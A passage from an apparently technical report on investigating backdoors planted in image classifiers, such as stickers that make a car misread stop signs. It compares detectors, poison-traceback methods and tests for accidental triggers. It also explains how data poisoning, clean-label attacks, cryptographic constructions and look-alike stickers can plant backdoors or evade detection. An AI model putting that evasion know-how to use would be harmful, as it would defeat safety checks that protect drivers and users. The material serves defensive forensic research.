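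### Newer attacks against older detectors

Yuan and colleagues tested STRIP on their photographs of real signs marked with fluorescent ink. On average, it lowered the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 95.2%, a difference of three photographs out of 104. They suggest that STRIP failed because the glowing mark covers an important part of the sign and is partly transparent, so an overlaid picture can easily obscure it. They give no false-positive rate, but a method that stops so few attacks would be of little use even without false alarms.

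They also compressed all the pictures as JPEG files, which removes fine detail, and trained the models on the compressed versions. The attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time with all four models. JPEG compression can destroy a faint pattern of pixels, but a glowing red heart remains visible.

Dao and colleagues tested their clean-label attack, which uses real sunglasses and tennis balls as triggers, against 15 defences and report that most failed. Spectral Signatures and a later method called SPECTRE removed some of the poisoned images, but often removed many clean ones too. Only 10% of the target class was poisoned in these experiments, and Spectral Signatures is designed to detect such a minority. Its partial success is some reason to think that Wenger and colleagues' high poisoning rate had made it look less effective than it was. The researchers argue in the 2024 version of their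 paper that their attack breaks the core assumptions behind representative defences. The training images contain no visible trigger, and the tennis ball is meant to work only on cats, so the attack is a poor match for a search based on the assumption that one pattern works on everything.

These tests give little evidence that backdoor detectors work reliably against physical triggers. ODSCAN achieved a high detection rate with a low false-positive rate, but on digital triggers. The tests on photographs of real objects either had much weaker results or reported no false-positive rate, and most used older methods. Running ODSCAN on an object detection model that has a real sticker as its trigger would be a useful next experiment.

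### Looking for a trigger that is no longer there

STRIP would be most useful to the engineers at the junction if the car had been running it when the car misread the sign and had saved the result. If the car saved only the picture, the engineers can run STRIP on it later with the same version of the model. At a locked door, STRIP could set off an alarm while the person in the glasses was still there.

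An alarm would not be strong evidence by itself. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a car that reads 1,000 ordinary signs raises about 50 false alarms. Low entropy also shows only that something in the picture strongly affects the answer, and an evasion sticker might do the same.

A model scan doesn't need the sticker or a picture of it, so the engineers can scan the model months later if they still have it. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Suppose one model in a hundred is backdoored. With ODSCAN's average rates, a scan of 10,000 models would flag about 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 580 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in seven would have a backdoor. If an investigator already had other evidence and put the probability of a backdoor at 50%, a positive scan would raise it to about 94%, and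 a negative one would lower it to about 5%.

For a physical trigger, those last two figures are too optimistic. Neural Cleanse missed every model with a bandana backdoor, so a negative result from it would not have lowered the probability of a backdoor. Researchers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical test will find.

The scan's details may help more than its verdict on whether the model has a backdoor. If the car misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the scan finds a small patch that causes the same error, the match is worth following up. The patch may suggest a colour, size or position for the engineers to test on a real sign. But the scan only finds a pattern that works on the model, and this may not look like the object someone put on the sign.

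A scan of the training data can show the trigger itself, as in the mosaic of stop signs with Post-it notes. The scan requires the original dataset, and preferably the original model, although the engineers could train another model on the same data. Neither this scan nor poison traceback can find poison that never reached the developer's dataset.

### Repairing the model and keeping the evidence

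The most obvious way to remove a backdoor is to delete the poisoned images and train again. Wenger and colleagues did this with the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged, but the attack's success rate fell by less than two percentage points. Too many poisoned images may have remained. If the scan caught 43% of about 143 poisoned photographs, about 80 were left. They would have made up 16% of the dataset, or more if the scan had also removed clean pictures, and Wenger and colleagues had found that 15% to 25% was enough for a successful attack.

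Xiang and colleagues suggest a repair that doesn't need the original data. The developer adds the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, labels them correctly and continues training the model so that it learns to ignore the trigger. This may work poorly if the reconstruction differs from the real object, since one backdoor can respond to several triggers.

Chen and colleagues describe another approach, a 2018 method that removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, stops when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, and then retrains the network. It suits a backdoor like the one in BadNets, where some neurons responded only to the yellow square. If a real object activates the same neurons as ordinary features, as Wenger and colleagues believe, removing inactive neurons might leave the backdoor in place. Chen and colleagues object that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures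 and requires a trusted set of images, which can be expensive to collect.

Dao and colleagues had more success with Neural Attention Distillation, in which the developer retrains a copy of the suspect model on a small clean dataset, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. Of the 15 defences, it is the only one they call effective against their attack without mentioning a high false-positive rate. A developer who has a few clean images but no training data could try it.

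These repairs all change the weights, which may be the only remaining record of the backdoor. Once a model has learned to ignore the sticker, investigators can no longer show by testing it that it once responded to the sticker. Xiang and colleagues advise users to discard a model that fails a scan and get another from a more trustworthy source. This is sensible for someone who wants a safe classifier, but deleting the only copy would end the investigation. A routine software update could also overwrite the weights before anyone suspects an attack.

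Engineers investigating an error should copy the model exactly as it was when the error occurred, record the file's hash and run every scan or repair on a duplicate. They should also keep the training data and the software that prepares the images. If the original model misreads a sign with a particular sticker and the repaired copy doesn't, the error depended on something the repair changed. That wouldn't show intent, because retraining can remove an accidental association as well as a planted one.

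## Telling a planted trigger from an accidental one

Suppose the engineers at the junction put the recovered yellow sticker back on the stop sign, and the car's classifier outputs "speed limit" every time. They then know that the sticker caused the error, but not whether someone trained the classifier to respond to it, because a classifier can learn the same response from data that nobody tampered with.

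### Triggers in public photographs

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as physical triggers, so that no new photographs were needed. A useful trigger has to appear often and alongside many other kinds of object, as a pencil might appear on a desk in one picture and next to a notebook in another.

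The team turned each image collection into a graph, in which every point is a kind of object and every link records how many pictures show both objects. They ignored links based on fewer than 15 pictures and looked for the most central points, using several standard measures of how well connected a point is. From the objects linked to each candidate trigger, they chose classes that rarely appear together, because a model might otherwise associate the target label with another object that recurs in the pictures. They kept a trigger only if it worked with at least five classes, each with 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. They also discarded human triggers such as eyes and hands, which would activate the backdoor by accident too often.

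Many candidate triggers remained in both ImageNet and Open Images. In ImageNet, jeans appear often enough with mopeds, toy poodles and photocopiers to qualify, as do chain-link fences with tigers, toucans and baseball players. The candidates in Open Images included wheels, chairs and jeans.

In their main experiment, Wenger and colleagues planted backdoors by giving the target label to genuine photographs containing a trigger object, such as jeans. These photographs made up 20% of the training data. For three triggers from Open Images, the attack success rate averaged 68%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor, which never gave the target label when the trigger appeared. The experiment shows that an attacker can plant a physical backdoor using only genuine photographs and wrong labels, but not that training on correct labels turns jeans into a trigger. An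 investigator who finds nothing odd in the pictures therefore can't conclude that the response arose by accident.

### How honest data creates a shortcut

An object can become a trigger without any wrong labels if it appears mostly with one class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give the example of ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, where adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier predict "tennis ball" even though nobody has tampered with the data. They also cite a finding that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, mention cows that always stand on grass.

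Suppose a highway agency puts yellow inspection stickers on its speed-limit signs and on nothing else. Every training picture with a sticker is then correctly labeled "speed limit". By the rule given earlier for a neuron that responds only to the sticker, each of these pictures raises the neuron's weight for "speed limit" by η(1 − *p*)*a*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to "speed limit". As with poisoned data, no picture lowers the weight.

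The difference lies in *p*. In an unpoisoned picture, the sign's shape and numerals already point to "speed limit". If they bring *p* to 0.98, the weight rises by only 0.02η*a*. In a poisoned picture, the sticker is on a stop sign, whose other features point to "stop". If *p* is 0.02, the weight rises by 0.98η*a*, or 49 times as much, and it keeps rising until the sticker outweighs the octagon. Unpoisoned data contain no stop signs with stickers, so training doesn't need to raise the sticker's weight that far. An accidental trigger of this kind should therefore usually have a weaker effect than a planted one.

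Some results from Khaddaj and colleagues support this. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured accuracy on pictures with the trigger. Accuracy fell from about 86% to between 11% and 13% when the poisoned pictures had wrong labels, but only to 72% when they were ordinary, correctly labeled pictures of the target class with the trigger added. The correctly labeled dataset resembles an unpoisoned one in which a mark happens to appear on one class.

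The strength of a response is still weak evidence of intent. Two attacks that used wrong labels and poisoned 1.5% of the data left accuracies of 20% and 50%, so the strength depends on more than the labels. An attacker can also use correct labels. Unpoisoned data can produce a strong shortcut if the signs are hard to read, because in a distant or foggy picture *p* may be low and the sticker may be the clearest clue.

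### One dataset with two possible histories

Khaddaj and colleagues claim more generally that, without assumptions about how natural images are distributed, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features already in the data. They start by comparing poisoned images with false entries in a table of measurements. A statistician who knows that genuine measurements follow a bell curve can be suspicious of entries that don't fit it, but nobody has a comparable description of unpoisoned photographs.

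In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat therefore worked as a backdoor trigger, although a cat in a hat is a plausible picture and "cat" is the right label for it. Conversely, a tennis ball works as a trigger in data that nobody has poisoned.

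Two identical datasets can contain the same pictures of cats in hats, supplied in one case by an attacker and in the other by a pet photographer who likes hats. A program that examines only the dataset or a model trained on it must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A better program wouldn't help, because the cases differ only in who supplied the pictures and why.

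Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples rather than a formal proof. The hats they pasted onto cats would not fool a careful viewer, though they expect better editing could. But their argument doesn't depend on editing, since an attacker could photograph real cats in real hats, or even use something already in the scene. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on backdoor detection, describes an attack in which the model misclassifies rams in green meadows but classifies all other rams correctly.

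The argument limits what anyone can prove about the history of a dataset or model by examining it alone. It doesn't apply to outside evidence, such as a record of who uploaded the pictures or a message in which someone discusses planting the trigger.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Any detector that distinguishes a planted trigger from an accidental one must assume something about how they differ. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, and others assume that poisoned images activate different neurons from clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption that an attacker could not violate without weakening the attack, and proposed assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset.

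To define strength, they consider what happens as training includes more images with a feature φ, such as a red square. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly *k* other such images are in the training set. The output is the score for the image's given label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more image:

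$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A model trained without any of the poisoned images shouldn't give the target label to a picture with the trigger, but a model trained on all of them should do so reliably, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, when training includes a fixed fraction of the poisoned images, *g* rises faster for the trigger than for any other feature that appears in equally many images.

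The investigator doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method works with individual images. For each attack, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much including any one training image raises or lowers the output on any other. Poisoned images strongly raise the output on one another, because the model learns the same connection between trigger and label from each. The method therefore searches for the group of images with the greatest influence on one another. An exact search would take too long, so it runs an approximate search from many random starting points and scores each image by how often it ends up in the group.

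Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight attacks. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training images, or 20% in one test with more poison, and trained again. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did at least as well on the first six attacks and reduced clean accuracy less. But accuracy on images with the trigger was 71% after it was used against one of the other two attacks, which placed the trigger on otherwise unaltered, correctly labeled images.

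The assumption initially failed in one of the eight tests. The attack had poisoned 5% of the images, and a random half of the data still contained so many of them that adding another made almost no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack worked very well. The estimated influences separated poisoned from clean images with a ROC-AUC of only 0.61, not far above chance. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.99. They could see what had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned. An investigator without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and wouldn't know which one to trust.

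Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to look for the planted one first. This makes sense for a developer who wants to remove anything an attacker could use, but it limits the method's use for attribution, because an honest dataset also has a strongest feature. Removing the images with the top 10% of scores discards images whether or not anyone has poisoned the dataset. Even in the tests with 1.5% poison, at least 85% of the images removed were clean. An investigator could use the list of removed images to decide which ones to examine, but not as proof that someone tampered with them.

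### A backdoor hidden by cryptography

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from anyone who examines the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for two constructions in which the trainer keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the model's answer by altering almost any input very slightly.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. An ordinary input fails the check and gets its usual answer. To use the backdoor, the trainer writes a valid signature into the input, for example in the least significant digits, and the check overrides the answer. If some functions are easy to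 compute but practically impossible to reverse, as cryptographers generally assume, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who can read the model's weights might still notice the check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It uses a simple kind of classifier that chooses between two answers by the sign of

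$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Here *x* is the input, and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the dot product of *g*ᵢ and *x*. The software draws *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random before training, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws every *g*ᵢ so that, for a secret key *k*, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

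To tell these *g*ᵢ from honestly drawn random numbers, an investigator would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve it, and they base some encryption on that belief. The trainer can use the agreed data and training program, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

These proofs do not apply to a yellow sticker that a car's classifier learned from poisoned photographs. They require a malicious trainer, and Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor made by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense. The proofs also use small, exact changes to the input, whereas a sticker makes a large change to part of the picture that varies with distance and light. A camera would probably lose a signature hidden in the last digits of each pixel's value.

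The second construction is also far simpler than a modern vision model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the constructions that resist weight inspection as mainly of theoretical interest, because they don't use the designs or training methods of modern classifiers. But this gap is narrowing, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a new result of this kind for pretrained image classifiers. A negative scan of a model from an untrusted trainer therefore doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

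### Comparing a trigger with the class it imitates

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to separate planted triggers from accidental ones. They found that scanners often report a backdoor in a clean model because two classes look alike. In one clean ImageNet model, a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of hummingbird pictures makes the model label 78% of them "junco", another small bird. The patch looks like a junco's eyes and beak.

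The same problem occurred with artificial traffic signs in round 2 of the TrojAI competition. One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A scanner constructed a patch resembling one of the symbols and flagged the model as backdoored because the patch changed the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round had accidental triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

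EX-RAY takes a trigger that a scanner has reconstructed and checks whether it works by imitating the target class. For stop signs and speed-limit signs, it would proceed as follows:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates the two classes. Swapping the values of these neurons between a picture of a stop sign and one of a speed-limit sign must swap the model's answers.
2. Find the smallest set that separates stop signs without the trigger from stop signs with it.
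3. Compare the two sets. If they largely overlap, the trigger is probably accidental.

Each set is a list with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, where 1 means that the neuron's value must be swapped completely. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the lists from the first two steps, EX-RAY treats the trigger as accidental when

$$\sum_i\min(M_{1i},M_{2i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1i},\,\sum_i M_{2i}\Big)$$

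The user sets the threshold β. Suppose the lists add up to 10 and 8. If their overlap is 6, the trigger shares three quarters of the smaller set with the natural difference between the classes, which suggests that it imitates that difference. If the overlap is 1, the trigger mostly uses neurons unrelated to that difference. Because the lists can vary by chance, a second check tests whether each list works in place of the other.

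Liu and colleagues used EX-RAY to filter the results of ABS, a scanner that reconstructs triggers. The table covers backdoors triggered by a coloured polygon in three TrojAI rounds and by a patch in a small set of ImageNet models.

| Models | Backdoored models found, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
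| TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

In round 2, ABS alone flagged 92% of the backdoored models and 39% of the clean ones, so a backdoored model was only 2.3 times as likely as a clean one to be flagged. Adding EX-RAY changed these rates to 72% and 3.4%, a ratio of about 21. This made a positive result much stronger evidence of a backdoor, but the number of backdoored models missed rose from 22 to 78. The improvement also held on models that the competition organisers had kept hidden, with ROC-AUC rising from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

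Liu and colleagues examined two of EX-RAY's errors. In one clean model, two classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance could make the model mistake one for the other. The disturbance didn't resemble either class, so EX-RAY wrongly treated it as planted. In a backdoored model, the two classes differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY mistook it for an accidental trigger. An attacker could cause this second error on purpose by choosing a sticker that resembles part of the target sign.

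EX-RAY is also better suited to accidental triggers that resemble a feature of the class, like the junco's beak, than to those the model merely associates with the class, like the inspection sticker. A sticker is not a defining feature of a speed-limit sign, so if the clean pictures used for the comparison show signs without stickers, EX-RAY would probably find little overlap and classify the accidental trigger as planted.

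In small tests with larger triggers, EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms. In one test, the backdoor responded to a combination of two ordinary objects, such as a car and an aeroplane. ABS alone flagged all 20 clean models and all five backdoored ones. Adding EX-RAY cut the false alarms to four, and all five backdoored models were still flagged. This is encouraging for physical triggers, but five backdoored models are too few to establish a detection rate, and the pictures were digital composites.

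In their summary of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues conclude that accidental triggers still make it hard to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies accidental triggers in models that process computer code, observes that planted triggers usually need not correspond to any meaningful feature. That distinction is of little use for physical backdoors, because a pair of sunglasses or a traffic cone is a meaningful feature whether or not someone chose it as a trigger.

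### What a positive result is worth

The calculation used earlier for flagged models also works for a single error. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unexplained errors comes from an attack, and a test is positive for 90% of attacks and 5% of other errors. The table applies these rates to 100,000 unexplained errors. All its numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Attacks | Other errors | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
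| An unexplained error | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| A positive test as well | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Tampered labels as well | 45 | 5 | 90% |

A positive test makes an attack about 18 times as likely as before, but the chance is still only about 2%.

The last row adds a second kind of evidence: stop signs with yellow stickers labeled "speed limit" in the training data. Suppose investigators would find such labels in half of all attacks and in 1 in 1,000 other cases. They would then expect to find them in 45 of the 90 attacks and about 5 of the 4,995 other errors, so finding them raises the chance of an attack to 90%.

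This result depends heavily on how often honest mistakes produce the same labels. An annotator may misunderstand an instruction, or a software fault may shift the labels of a whole batch. If such mistakes produced these labels in 1 case in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance of an attack would be about 47%. The investigator should therefore compare how often signs with and without stickers are mislabeled. If 30 of 40 stop signs with stickers have the wrong label, but only 10 of 5,000 without stickers do, ordinary carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference.

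Finding no wrong labels is much less informative, because some attacks leave none. On the same assumptions, it would lower the chance of an attack after a positive test from 1.8% to about 0.9%. The clean-label attacks by Dao and colleagues leave no wrong labels, and some attackers don't touch the data at all. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors by editing a trained model's weights directly, with success rates of at least 96% (*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021).

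The label evidence is useful because it does not come from the model's behaviour. A second scan of the same model may add very little, because an accidental trigger that causes a false alarm in one scanner will probably cause one in another. A second positive result would raise the chance of an attack from 1.8% to about 24% if the two scanners' errors were independent, but would leave it unchanged if they made exactly the same errors.

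A false-alarm rate from a laboratory may also be too low for a real case. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, a detector with no false alarms in its first tests flagged two of six clean models after some of them had been trained with smaller steps. A correction to the method removed both errors, but only because the researchers had varied the training. The problem is worse for the engineers at the junction because they have shown that the sticker causes the error, so the main innocent explanation left is an accidental trigger, the kind of case that scanners most often get wrong. They can't use the 5% rate for ordinary clean models in the calculation. They can't reuse the starting figure of 1 in 1,000 either, because their experiment has already ruled out most ordinary errors.

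If a contractor trained the model, the engineers can get more evidence by repeating the training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes this as a way to detect backdoors without assuming anything about the trigger. The engineers would train several new models on their own copy of the data, using the settings the contractor was supposed to use, and test each one on the stop sign with the sticker. If the new models also classify it as a speed limit sign, the cause is probably in the data, though it could still be either deliberate poisoning or a coincidental pattern. If none of them does, the data alone are unlikely to explain the response, and the engineers have a reason to investigate what the contractor did.

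## Tracing a misclassification back to its source

If nobody recovered the sticker, the engineers have only a report of one wrong answer. To use poison traceback, they need the image that the model misclassified. A new photograph of the bare sign can't replace it, because the model correctly labels that photograph "stop". That leaves no error to trace, and the training images that best explain the answer are ordinary stop signs.

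However, if a recorder kept one of the camera's frames from the car's approach, the engineers can trace the error without the sticker.

### Clearing the innocent images

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, describe the best-tested traceback method. They assume that the investigator has the exact picture the model misread, the wrong label it assigned, the model, the software that trained it and all the training data. They also assume that the attacker poisoned at most half of the data and had no other access to training.

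Poisoned images teach the model something that the rest of the data doesn't support. If the engineers removed a group of innocent images and trained again, the model should be at least as confident in the wrong answer as before. If they removed the poisoned images, that confidence should collapse. Let *x*ₐ be the recorded picture, *y*ₐ the wrong label, θ the model's weights and θ⁻ the weights after the removal of a group of images. The method clears the group if

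$$\ell(\theta^-,x_a,y_a)\;\le\;\ell(\theta,x_a,y_a)$$

In a test with the BadNets yellow square on CIFAR-10, the loss for the wrong label averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Removing an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), and removing a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

Nobody could test every possible group of images, so the method narrows the search in five steps:

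1. Compute a "fingerprint" for each training image, which estimates how the weights of the last layer would change if the model forgot that image.
2. Divide the images into two clusters with similar fingerprints, using a fast version of k-means.
3. Make a copy of the model "unlearn" one cluster. The copy continues training until it gives every label the same probability on those images, while still labelling the other images as before. This is much cheaper than training a new model.
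4. Run the recorded picture through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, clear the cluster.
5. Divide the remaining images again, and repeat until the program can't split or clear any more. The images that are left are the ones responsible for the error.

The fingerprint has a simple form. For the weight that connects neuron *j* in the last hidden layer to the score for label *k*, it contains the number

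$$\Big(p_k-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\,h_j$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to label *k*, *K* is the number of labels and *h*ⱼ is the neuron's output. If the model gives two images the same probabilities, their fingerprints differ only in the neuron outputs. Like Activation Clustering, the method therefore needs the trigger to leave some mark in the last hidden layer. Unlike Activation Clustering, it doesn't have to guess which cluster is suspicious, because the recorded error decides that.

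### A test with real glasses

Shan and colleagues ran nine tests and averaged each test's results over 1,000 errors. In every test, at least 98.4% of the images the method listed were poisoned (precision), and the method listed at least 96.8% of the poisoned images (recall). The table shows five of the nine tests.

| Attack | Training images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
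| Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 11 |
| Yellow square, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 143 |
| Computed patch, faces | 2,622,000 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 209 |
| Real glasses, faces | 762 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 2 |
| Correct labels and no trigger, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 19 |

The attack in the last row uses poisoned images to make the model misclassify one particular unaltered picture. These poisoned images lie closer to the innocent ones, and the method needed about 11 rounds of clustering to isolate them, compared with no more than four for the attacks with wrong labels.

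The test with glasses, the only one of the nine with a physical trigger, used photographs that Wenger and colleagues had taken of their volunteers. With a tenth of the images poisoned, or about 76, the method missed about two poisoned images on average and almost never listed a clean one. The missed photographs seem to have contributed little to the attack. Repeating it without them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

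This result is encouraging, but it comes from ten people, one kind of object and a dataset about 1,700 times smaller than ImageNet. The researchers also had each misclassified picture exactly as the model received it. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with stickers on road signs, where the trigger may be only a few pixels wide.

A small error rate can also produce many false leads in a large dataset. If a tenth of ImageNet is poisoned, a list of about 128,000 suspect images with 99.1% precision includes roughly 1,150 clean ones.

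### Why scoring images one at a time fails

Traceback is a special case of training-data attribution, the problem of finding which training images led to a particular answer. An ideal measure of the influence of a group of images *S* would compare two complete training runs, with θ₋ₛ standing for the weights that result when *S* is left out:

$$I(S)=\ell(\theta_{-S},x_a,y_a)-\ell(\theta,x_a,y_a)$$

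Retraining for every group would take far too long. Influence functions, the standard shortcut, estimate the effect of removing each image separately, and the investigator then ranks the images by score. When Shan and colleagues used them to trace the yellow square on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

The low scores make sense if the backdoor depends on many images together. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 5,000 images were poisoned. Removing any one leaves thousands of others that train the model to give the same response, so each image appears to have almost no influence.

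Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure influence by uncertainty instead of loss. They approximate the network with a simpler statistical model that predicts a range of possible outputs *f* for the recorded picture, and calculate how much wider that range becomes without the images in *S*. If *H* is the entropy of the prediction and *D* the whole training set, the score is

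$$I(S)=H[\,f\mid D\setminus S\,]-H[\,f\mid D\,]$$

The program selects images one at a time and accounts for those it has already selected, so it doesn't treat near-duplicates as separate information.

Tailor and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by planting ten backdoors, each with 50 poisoned images. The poisoned images made up 1% of the dataset and had small black-and-white patterns in the corner. Each method had to list the 50 images most relevant to a given error. The new method found practically all of the poisoned images, while the best influence-function method found about 6% and choosing at random found about 1%.

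A much simpler method, which looks for training images with similar activations in the last hidden layer, found 98.5% of the poisoned images. The digital pattern was evidently so distinctive that this comparison was nearly enough, but a pair of glasses might be harder to find this way. The task was easier than a real investigation because the program returned exactly as many images as had been poisoned. An investigator wouldn't know that number, and the program would return 50 images even if nobody had poisoned any. The score also has no sign, so it measures how much an image affected the model's certainty but not whether the image pushed the model towards the wrong label.

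*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% precision and 95% recall from clustering the activations of images under the wrong label, but it tests only one attack, which has no trigger. The paper's text identifies the cluster nearer to the misclassified picture as the poison, while its algorithm selects the farther one, so other researchers would have to determine which version produced the results.

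### Was the error due to poisoning?

An investigator doesn't know at the start whether the training data was poisoned, so Shan and colleagues use the first round of clustering to check. They reason that an ordinary mistake or an evasion attack depends on fine details of the model, so unlearning either of the two large clusters should disrupt the misclassification. If the first round can't rule out either cluster as the source, the program reports that poisoning didn't cause the error.

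They checked this on 100 errors from each of four evasion attacks on each of five datasets, plus 100 ordinary mistakes per dataset. In all 2,500 cases, the program correctly reported no poisoning. But the evasion attacks altered image files directly, and a printed sticker designed to work from many angles may depend less on the model's fine details.

Accidental triggers are a more serious gap. If the model had learned its response from ordinary photographs of inspection stickers, unlearning them would correct the error, while unlearning other images wouldn't. The method would probably identify these photographs correctly as the cause but list them as poison, even though nobody had planted them.

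A negative result also applies only to the dataset the investigator tested. Shan and colleagues exclude attacks on the model's weights from their study.

They also tested whether an attacker who knew about the method could disrupt it. Precision and recall stayed above 90%, and several of the attacker's countermeasures weakened the attack itself. They left physical triggers out of these tests because an attacker can't easily modify a real object in the ways required, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would perform against a determined attacker who uses a physical trigger.

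### Separating the trigger from the picture

A carmaker that bought its classifier may have the model and the misclassified picture but none of the training data. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this situation. The method needs the model, a few attack pictures, about 100 clean pictures, and a network that can generate realistic pictures of the same general kind.

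For a trigger that covers part of the image, BEAGLE uses the same formula as trigger reconstruction. A scanner such as Neural Cleanse already has the clean pictures, but BEAGLE starts with the attack picture and has to recover the clean picture, the mask and the pattern. It begins with poor guesses and improves them in turn, because a better estimate of either the clean picture or the trigger helps it estimate the other more precisely. The recovered trigger should also cause the wrong answer when BEAGLE adds it to many other clean pictures.

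In tests on ten kinds of attack, the models correctly classified all the recovered clean pictures, compared with 38% for an earlier method, Februus. The recovered triggers had a 96% success rate, compared with 45% for Februus. An investigator can use the recovered picture and trigger to test whether an object caused the error, by comparing the model's output with and without the object. A new photograph of the bare sign from the same position would be a useful check, because the generating network may have changed other parts of the picture.

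BEAGLE also uses the recovered triggers to search other models. It groups similar triggers, describes how their shape, size and colour vary, and builds a scanner that looks for triggers within that range. Cheng and colleagues tested the scanners on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of five attacks, and the scanners classified 88% to 98% of the models correctly. Adding the recovered triggers to pictures and watching for errors identified 55% to 83% correctly, because a trigger planted in one model usually doesn't work on another. A carmaker that found one backdoored model could use such a scanner to check others from the same supplier.

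None of the ten attacks used a photographed object. The main tests also provided ten pictures from each attack, whereas the engineers at the junction would have at best a series of nearly identical frames of one sign. They may not need BEAGLE to find a visible sticker, since they can see it in the frame. The method would help more if the frame showed several unusual objects or a faint mark that nobody had noticed.

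### Tracing an error to a contributor

Some developers never hold all the training data. In federated learning, each contributor trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them and starts another round. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces an error to contributors instead of images. For this to work, the server must have saved the model and the contributors' changes at several points during training.

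Their method, FLForensics, calculates how far each contributor's changes moved the model towards the wrong answer. If *g*ᵢ,ₜ is the change that contributor *i* sent in round *t*, θₜ the model's weights in that round and αₜ the size of the server's step, the score is

$$s_i=-\sum_t\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x_a,y_a)\cdot g_{i,t}$$

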